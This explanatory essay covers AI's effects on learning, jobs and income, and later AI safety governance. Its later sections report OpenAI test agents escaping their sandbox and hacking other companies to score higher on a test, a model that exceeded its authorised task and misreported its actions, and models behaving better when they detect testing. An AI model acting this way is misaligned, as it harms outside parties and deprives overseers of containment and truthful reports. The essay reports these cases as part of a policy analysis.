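AI chatbots spread much as phones did in Kerala. Companies offered them, people tried them, and no government had to plan it. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). As far as access goes, this supports the automatic view. It's harder to establish whether users are better off and whether other people lose, and researchers have measured the effects on single tasks much better than those on whole economies.

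### Which workers improve most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2025. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained a little speed but sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

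A randomised experiment with a wider range of people had similar results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026) describes how 1,174 adults tackled a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. AI helped people at every level of education, but those with less education gained most. When everyone then worked without AI, education still affected how well they did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that experiments like this isolate the effect of the tool well, but workplace trials better show how people behave on the job.

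Beginners don't always gain the most from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another 2026 study, by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI.

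Even when beginners improve, their pay may not rise. If each agent handles 15 per cent more issues an hour and customers bring no more issues, 87 agents can do the work of 100. The company could raise wages, serve more customers or hire fewer people, and a study of one company can't show which is typical. Marciniak also describes research on freelancers in occupations such as writing and illustration. Their employment and earnings fell after ChatGPT and AI image generators appeared, even among those with strong records.

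### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

The design of a chatbot can matter as much as access to it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two designs on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others also had a chatbot designed as a tutor.

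Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the solution to each problem and common student mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints rather than the answer. The table shows estimated average scores out of 100.

| How students practised | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| With the plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
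| With the tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, so its safeguards prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did worse mainly because they had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The message students most often sent it was "What is the answer?" It replied correctly only about half the time, but its mistakes explained little of the fall in exam scores. Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which may make copying more tempting.

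Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, so competition for their business would not necessarily have improved the product.

Later experiments don't support a simple rule that school chatbots should always withhold answers. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They let some students use any AI tool and gave them an ordinary ChatGPT account. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

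Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. Those who had it write their essays handed in better work that day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without AI. This fits the Turkish result but is weak evidence by itself, because the students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9 per cent of users, probably fewer than a dozen people, mainly had it do the work.

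Skill in using AI may also affect who gains from it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes an experiment on using AI to study a technical subject. People who were good at questioning the AI and checking its output gained the most, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Giving people a map of the concepts they needed to learn narrowed the differences.

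### How much good evidence there is on schools

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, reviews research up to June 2026. Of the 1,686 papers collected, only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those examined AI tools for students. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article about the review, Schwartz (2026) notes that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

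The small number of good studies matters because weaker research looks much more favourable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in this research.

Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce their work, although neither use had consistent effects. They also found directly conflicting evidence on how AI tools should be designed. In one American study, college students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better than students whose chatbots first offered hints and encouragement. In German middle schools, a chatbot with extra prompts about motivation and study methods did no better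 than an ordinary one. An AI tutor added to an American mathematics platform helped with the practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

Tools for teachers had mixed effects too. Real-time suggestions helped less experienced American tutors teach better. But Turkish teachers given a general AI assistant mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, and test scores fell in the classes of teachers whose students had previously done worse.

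Teachers' contributions may be part of what makes an AI tutor effective. Teachers wrote the solutions and warnings that went into the Turkish tutoring chatbot, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from a tool that instructors designed. But if a law passed in 2024 had required every school chatbot to withhold answers, it would have followed the best study then available and banned a design that later worked well elsewhere. That supports Thierer's preference for trial and error. However, trial and error only works if somebody tests students after taking the AI away, because neither practice scores nor students' opinions revealed the harm in Turkey.

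### Why fewer young people are getting hired

To learn whether AI changes how many people have jobs, economists compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little, because experiments can't show this.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three.

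The study's headline result, a 19 per cent shortfall in young people's employment in the exposed occupations, comes from these figures. For every 100 young people who worked in those occupations at the start, 89 did at the end. If their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations, there would have been 110. Nearly half of the gap between 89 and 110 comes from growth in the other occupations, so the 19 per cent is not a count of lost jobs.

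Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. The gap for young workers came mostly from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work, as the distinction between displaced and new tasks would suggest. Base pay hardly changed.

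Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and trends in exposed and less exposed occupations had differed somewhat before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation altogether, though they were responding to an earlier version of the paper that estimated the decline at 16 per cent.

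One rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which hit technology firms hard. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

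A sharp drop in the hiring of young people may barely show up in total employment. Suppose 10,000 people work in an occupation and employers hire 500 young people a year to replace those who leave. If employers cut this hiring by a fifth, 100 fewer young people get jobs that year, but total employment falls by only 1 per cent.

Young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI, so general weakness in the job market is a poor explanation for the American gap. If that were the main cause, their employment should have fallen by similar amounts in exposed and less exposed occupations.

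The young workers who seem to be losing out resemble the beginners who gained most from AI in the customer-support study. A tool that makes beginners nearly as good as experienced colleagues helps those who already have jobs, but it may also mean that the firm needs fewer beginners. A graduate whom nobody hires doesn't lower the average wage, because it counts only people in work, and the same was true of the women who lost their spinning work.

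### Productivity and the workers' share of income

AI could already be making the whole American economy more productive, but by too little to notice in national statistics, though the effect might eventually show up there. Nobody can observe the economy of 2026 without AI for comparison. If AI makes people 15 per cent faster at tasks that take up a tenth of all working hours, output per hour rises by about 1.5 per cent. Spread over three years, that is half a point a year, and changes in investment or in the mix of industries can easily move productivity by as much. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, add that productivity often dips when firms adopt a new technology, because they first have to reorganise their work.

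It's also hard to isolate AI's effect on the labour share, because the American share had been slowly falling for decades before ChatGPT. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others that found AI development lowered the labour share in European regions. But AI could lower the share without replacing any workers. For example, a company that sells chips to data centres may earn enormous profits during a building boom, and those profits raise total income much more than they raise wages.

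### Forecasts of growth

Because there is so little to measure, most large claims about AI and the economy are forecasts. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, makes the moderate forecast that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would leave the world economy about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

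Georgieva also writes that AI will affect, or "expose", about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. A job is exposed if AI could do or assist with much of the work, so the figures include people whom AI makes more productive and don't predict how many jobs will disappear. In the 2024 study behind the figures, IMF researchers judged that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit. Georgieva sees "no apparent impact on the job market" as a whole so far, although demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 per cent in Asia and the Pacific.

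Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI, but they are also less able to use it. By the IMF's index, advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries. Comin and Mestieri found that, for earlier inventions, gaps between countries in how much people used a technology often outlasted gaps in when it arrived.

Economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) describes a much wider range of scenarios published by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The economy grows by 2.4 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 5.4 per cent in the substantial one and 15.4 per cent in the extreme one, which would double its size in about 29, 13 and 5 years. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among people who do cognitive work, so average income could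 rise quickly while many people lost their jobs.

Coyle objects that such scenarios account for what AI can supply but not what people need. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a technology that becomes abundant soon stops driving it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of the British economy, and printing 0.5 per cent. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while people spend more on relationships, trust and things made by hand.

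Her argument is convincing about the size of the AI industry, but it is weaker evidence of how much people will benefit. Cheap light improved lives enormously even though people now spend little on it. Her argument also implies a limit on growth only if important work remains that AI cannot do. Suppose a service takes two hours of work, one that AI can do and one that needs a person. If AI does the first hour, the same people can provide twice as much of the service, but no more than that, however good the AI becomes. If AI and robots could do the second hour too, that limit would disappear.

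### Two models of who should pay whom

Whatever stays scarce as AI improves will command a high price, so it determines whom a government could tax. Two papers from 2026 make opposite assumptions about what will stay scarce.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the scarce input to AI is the work of people who know how to build it. AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, such as routine coders. Suppose, to simplify, that only builders make AI, and one builder can make enough to replace ten coders. Firms will then pay a builder ten times as much as a coder, because if they paid less, they would gain by hiring more builders to replace more coders. When AI improves and a builder can replace twenty coders, the ratio rises to twenty.

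The table follows this simplified case from when AI first becomes worth using. The starting incomes are invented and add up to 100. The last two columns show the share of the builders' income that the government would have to transfer to the replaceable workers.

| AI productivity (start = 1) | Income of replaceable workers | Income of AI builders | Income of everyone else | Tax that keeps replaceable workers at 30 | Tax that lets all gain equally |
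|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 22 | 29 | 52 | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 15 | 41 | 56 | 36% | 45% |
| 16 | 7 | 69 | 76 | 34% | 56% |
| 64 | 3 | 109 | 111 | 25% | 59% |

When AI productivity first doubles, total income rises by only 3 per cent, but the workers AI can replace lose about a quarter of theirs. Compensating them is therefore hardest early on, when there is little new income to share. Later it becomes easy to maintain their old standard of living, but letting them share fully in growth requires a tax that keeps rising.

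If a single company controlled AI, the government could tax its profits to compensate the workers AI replaced. Jackson and Kanik find that these profits would at first be too small, so the government would also have to tax the builders. As AI improved, the tax on profits would eventually be enough.

The competitive version of the model assumes that taxes don't discourage work. It also has no owners of chips or data centres, so all income goes to workers of one kind or another. That is a serious omission because companies are now spending on data centres at a rate that Georgieva says will probably exceed what investors once spent on railways.

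Growiec and colleagues put those owners at the centre. In their model, output requires both physical capital, such as computers, robots and buildings, and thinking, which people or AI can supply:

output = F(capital, thinking), where thinking = G(people, AI)

Capital and thinking are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. How income is divided then depends on whether AI can replace people. If AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, people keep a stable share of income, and AI's share shrinks towards zero as it becomes plentiful, much as Coyle predicts. But if AI can do every essential task better than people, thinking becomes abundant, only capital is scarce, and the share of income going to capital's owners rises towards 100 per cent.

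The mechanism resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, except that in Allen's model each new machine needed a worker, so investment eventually raised wages. Here AI can operate the new machines, so investment doesn't raise wages.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality in such a world. To see why, suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $60 and owners of capital earn $40. A 20 per cent tax on wages raises $12, and the same tax on capital income raises $8. If the economy later produces $200 but workers earn only $20 of it, the wage tax raises $4 and the capital tax raises $36.

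They deliberately left how people save and invest out of their framework, so it can't show how much a tax on capital would slow growth. They also assume that people remain in control of AI and that capital stays as unequally owned as it is today. American wealth is already far more concentrated than income. On the Gini index, where 0 means equality and 1 means one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership more than 0.9.

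### Proposals for sharing the gains

The most direct response to concentrated ownership is to spread ownership more widely. Growiec and colleagues favour "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggests a similar policy in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It proposes a public wealth fund through which every citizen would benefit from AI-driven growth. Alaska has run such a fund on oil revenue for decades and pays residents a yearly dividend from it.

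Alaska's money came from oil on public land, however, and governments don't own the AI companies. A fund that buys shares at market prices is already paying for the profits investors expect, so it gains only if AI companies exceed those expectations, and taxpayers lose if the companies fall short. A country could also tax the companies and invest the proceeds, but many countries have few AI companies to tax.

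Some AI companies have accepted that they may pay more tax. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's suggestion that governments rely more on "capital-based revenues", including higher taxes on large capital gains and on corporate income. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that a solution would "involve taxes on people like me". But investors can respond to higher taxes by moving money abroad or investing less. If Jackson and Kanik are right that AI still leaves plenty of work for people, less investment could also lower wages for nurses and teachers. Georgieva recommends the less ambitious step of making sure that tax systems neither favour automation too much nor hold it back.

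Governments can also support people's incomes directly, for example with a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, or about a tenth of the national economy, and most of the money would go to people whom AI had not harmed. The payments might also lead some people to work less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, reports on a three-year American experiment in which payments of $1,000 a month reduced the share of recipients in the labour force by about 2 percentage points. This would matter less if AI did most of the work.

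Unemployment insurance costs much less, because it pays only people who have lost a job. But the American payroll records suggest that employers are mostly declining to hire young people rather than dismissing them. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the existing system could miss the group that has fallen furthest behind.

Almost everyone supports training, including Georgieva, who wants governments to teach young people and displaced workers the skills to use AI. In Goldin and Katz's history of American schooling, a growing supply of graduates narrowed the pay gap. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, the pay ratio between AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so training a million more builders would help those million people without closing the gap for anyone else. Trainers also have to guess which skills AI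 won't soon acquire.

Much training happens in junior jobs, where people learn things that textbooks don't teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment was growing for experienced workers in occupations that depend on this kind of knowledge. Firms that stop hiring beginners save money now but will have fewer experienced people to hire later. Each firm would rather let its competitors do the training, which makes this a collective action problem. A government could subsidise junior jobs in the way Smith proposes to subsidise wages, but it would also pay for many people firms would have hired anyway.

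## Whether companies or governments will correct the harms of AI

If firms train too few beginners, a shortage of experienced workers will appear gradually, and governments will have time to respond. Companies or governments eventually dealt with most earlier harms of technology after damage appeared and somebody recognised the cause. This process took 50 years for leaded petrol in the United States.

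In 2026 OpenAI went through the same steps within weeks. On 21 July it revealed that agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, the journalist Seetharaman reported.

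In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model in September.

That was a quick correction. But the harm fell on companies that had no part in the test, which makes it an external cost, and OpenAI itself decided how much to spend on preventing a repeat.

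### What companies have done on their own

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within the task it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

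Commercial motives could explain part of this decision. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and hide that it did. Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

Dario Amodei believes competition can also reward caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an executive's account of his own company, and he gives no figures.

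OpenAI's recent models show mixed progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better than an earlier model at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. But its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within its instructions.

Good conduct doesn't come automatically with more advanced technology. Even a good test result is not conclusive, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

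OpenAI itself ran the tests that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and set the standard the model had to meet. Anthropic has allowed some outside scrutiny. Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent reviewers with access like that of employees. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

### Why rivals may not slow down alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

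The employees' request makes sense as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. The invented figures below show what one lab earns, minus its own losses from accidents.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| This lab races | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Suppose two AI labs would each earn $1 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. If both race for this reason, they earn $2 billion each, but they would have earned $4 billion each if both had slowed down. A fine of more than $1 billion for racing would change their choice. So would a reputation for caution that brought in more than $1 billion extra from customers, which could allow a race to the top without a law.

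A lab that agrees to slow down also needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the deal. Setting up inspections and developing ways to monitor computing power take time. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, companies and governments may be unable to cooperate when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods.

Slowing down alone has sometimes been easier for a company than the example suggests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. But a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than by delaying for a year.

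When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told him to go ahead, since Anthropic was at the frontier. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports both replies and notes that Congress had written an antitrust bill the labs wanted but was preparing to vote on a different one, on electricity costs. Under antitrust law, a court might treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as an illegal cartel.

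Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Ostrom found that lasting voluntary arrangements tend to have penalties as well as monitors, whereas a company that breaks this accord risks embarrassment but not a fine.

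### What Amodei asked Congress to require

In September, Anthropic chief Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he outlined a five-part law. He still opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises most of the details, and VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) gives the proposed waiting period. The table's last column is an assessment of where the burden would probably fall.

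| Proposed rule | What a developer would have to do | Who would find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins | Smaller frontier developers |
| Testing and auditing | Let officials or licensed testers examine models, and obey an order to stop training or release | Developers of the riskiest models |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like that of employees | Smaller frontier developers |
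| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next | The fastest developers |
| Pacing | Hold back models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Developers of the most capable models |

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI. Anthropic has promised to follow a shorter version, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build better AI. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

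In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add about 12 to 18 months. The difference shows how much less a company will do alone than it says everyone should do together, as the two-lab example predicts.

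OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they did not say that a government should enforce those limits.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

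The argument about fixed costs is economically sound. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on complying, while one with $40 million would spend half. Established drug companies gained from the 1962 amendments for a similar reason.

Whether this would happen with AI depends on which developers the law covers. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October counted a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's objection that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He had a point, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI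 released in 2023, already took about twice that amount. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers smaller and smaller firms.

The November proposal fits the charge less well, because companies seeking protection from competition and from courts usually ask for the opposite of what Amodei wants. The proposal would let an agency stop Anthropic's own training runs, and its waiting period would hold back the fastest companies most, giving others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

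But a company's interests can shape the details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the October draft would have let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November version would let officials act before a danger is imminent.

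Sacks's criticism is a good reason to change who the law covers, but not to go without one. California reserves the heaviest duties in its own AI safety law for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Exempting small models also carries a risk, since people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

Some critics of AI companies want rules but don't want the companies to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 but argues that no private company should have the final say on releasing a potentially dangerous product.

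### The rules in force and whether they work

As of December 2026, the European Union has the broadest AI law. Its AI Act has banned some uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break these rules in August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

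The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Narrower laws apply, including a 2025 law that requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, whether real or made by AI.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to curb state AI laws, but Parekh notes that both Republican and Democratic states kept passing them.

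China regulates AI through separate rules rather than one general law. Since 2023, companies whose public chatbots can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which shows that government rules can change how companies' models behave. But this restriction protects the government rather than the public.

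There is little evidence that any of these laws has prevented serious harm. Suppose a law cuts the chance of an AI disaster from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Most likely no disaster would happen in the next few years with or without the law, so nobody could tell whether it had worked.

Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so nobody could tell who was breaking it.

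A rule can also disrupt work as soon as it takes effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. The study doesn't measure how much users benefited from OpenAI's changes.

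### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be time to improve the rules that govern AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects depend on how fast people adopt it as well as how fast companies improve it. Factories took about 40 years to gain fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and airlines to adopt AI cautiously too, since mistakes there can do serious harm and rules already apply.

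They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. For example, a bank that limits what any one account can do is safer from a thief, whether or not the thief uses AI. They distrust policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because a single failure could then affect everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that access and use differ. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Early in 2026 they and several colleagues tested 14 AI models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which would give a careful employer good reason to wait. The best models have improved a great deal since then.

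In a November 2025 article written with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems that matched people at almost everything.

Slow adoption of AI protects people only from harms that depend on customers using it. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked other companies during a test, before any customer had bought or installed them. The proposal that companies assess models they use only in their own laboratories is meant to address harms of this kind.

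The speed of lawmaking matters too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. If Congress takes five years to respond to a problem that grows by 10 per cent a year, the problem will be about 60 per cent larger by then. If the problem doubles every six months, it will be about 1,000 times as large.

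### Harm that nobody can reverse

Buterin is optimistic because people have repeatedly used new technology to fix the damage done by older technology. One reply is that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had existed for years before people fixed them, but nobody would be able to fix a failure of AI that killed most people or gave AI permanent control. Buterin largely accepts this. He writes that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and deserves unusual care, and he wants inventors to prioritize technologies that help people defend themselves.

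A small risk also adds up if people keep taking it. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible disaster. Over 20 generations, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the harm were repairable, people could learn from the first accident and reduce the risk for later generations, but an irreversible disaster would leave them no chance to do so.

The ozone treaty suggests that people don't always have to wait for harm before they act. Chemists warned about CFCs, and the United States restricted them, years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. But chemists could test each step of the reaction in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of when an AI system will escape control, and testing doesn't yet make up for that. After its first tests of Astra, OpenAI could say only that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.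 Near misses such as the July hacking incident can help if companies disclose them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster well enough to base policy on it. The 1 per cent above is invented, and the true figure could be far higher or close to zero. This objection weakens the case for very burdensome measures, such as a long worldwide ban, much more than the case for outside testing and incident reports, which are less burdensome and would help people find out how large the risk is.

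### Whether institutions would still need people

AI could also harm people without a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, leaders will have less reason to care what most people want, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

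They describe this as a gradual process that competition would drive. A company that insists on human managers might lose business to one run by AI, and a country that does the same might fall behind its rivals. The changes would also reinforce each other, since the owners of profitable AI companies could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Several earlier reforms depended on the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The car workers who struck in 1937 could hurt General Motors by stopping production, but a strike by people whose jobs AI already does would not hurt an employer. Governments would also come to depend on the owners of capital, rather than workers, for most of their tax revenue.

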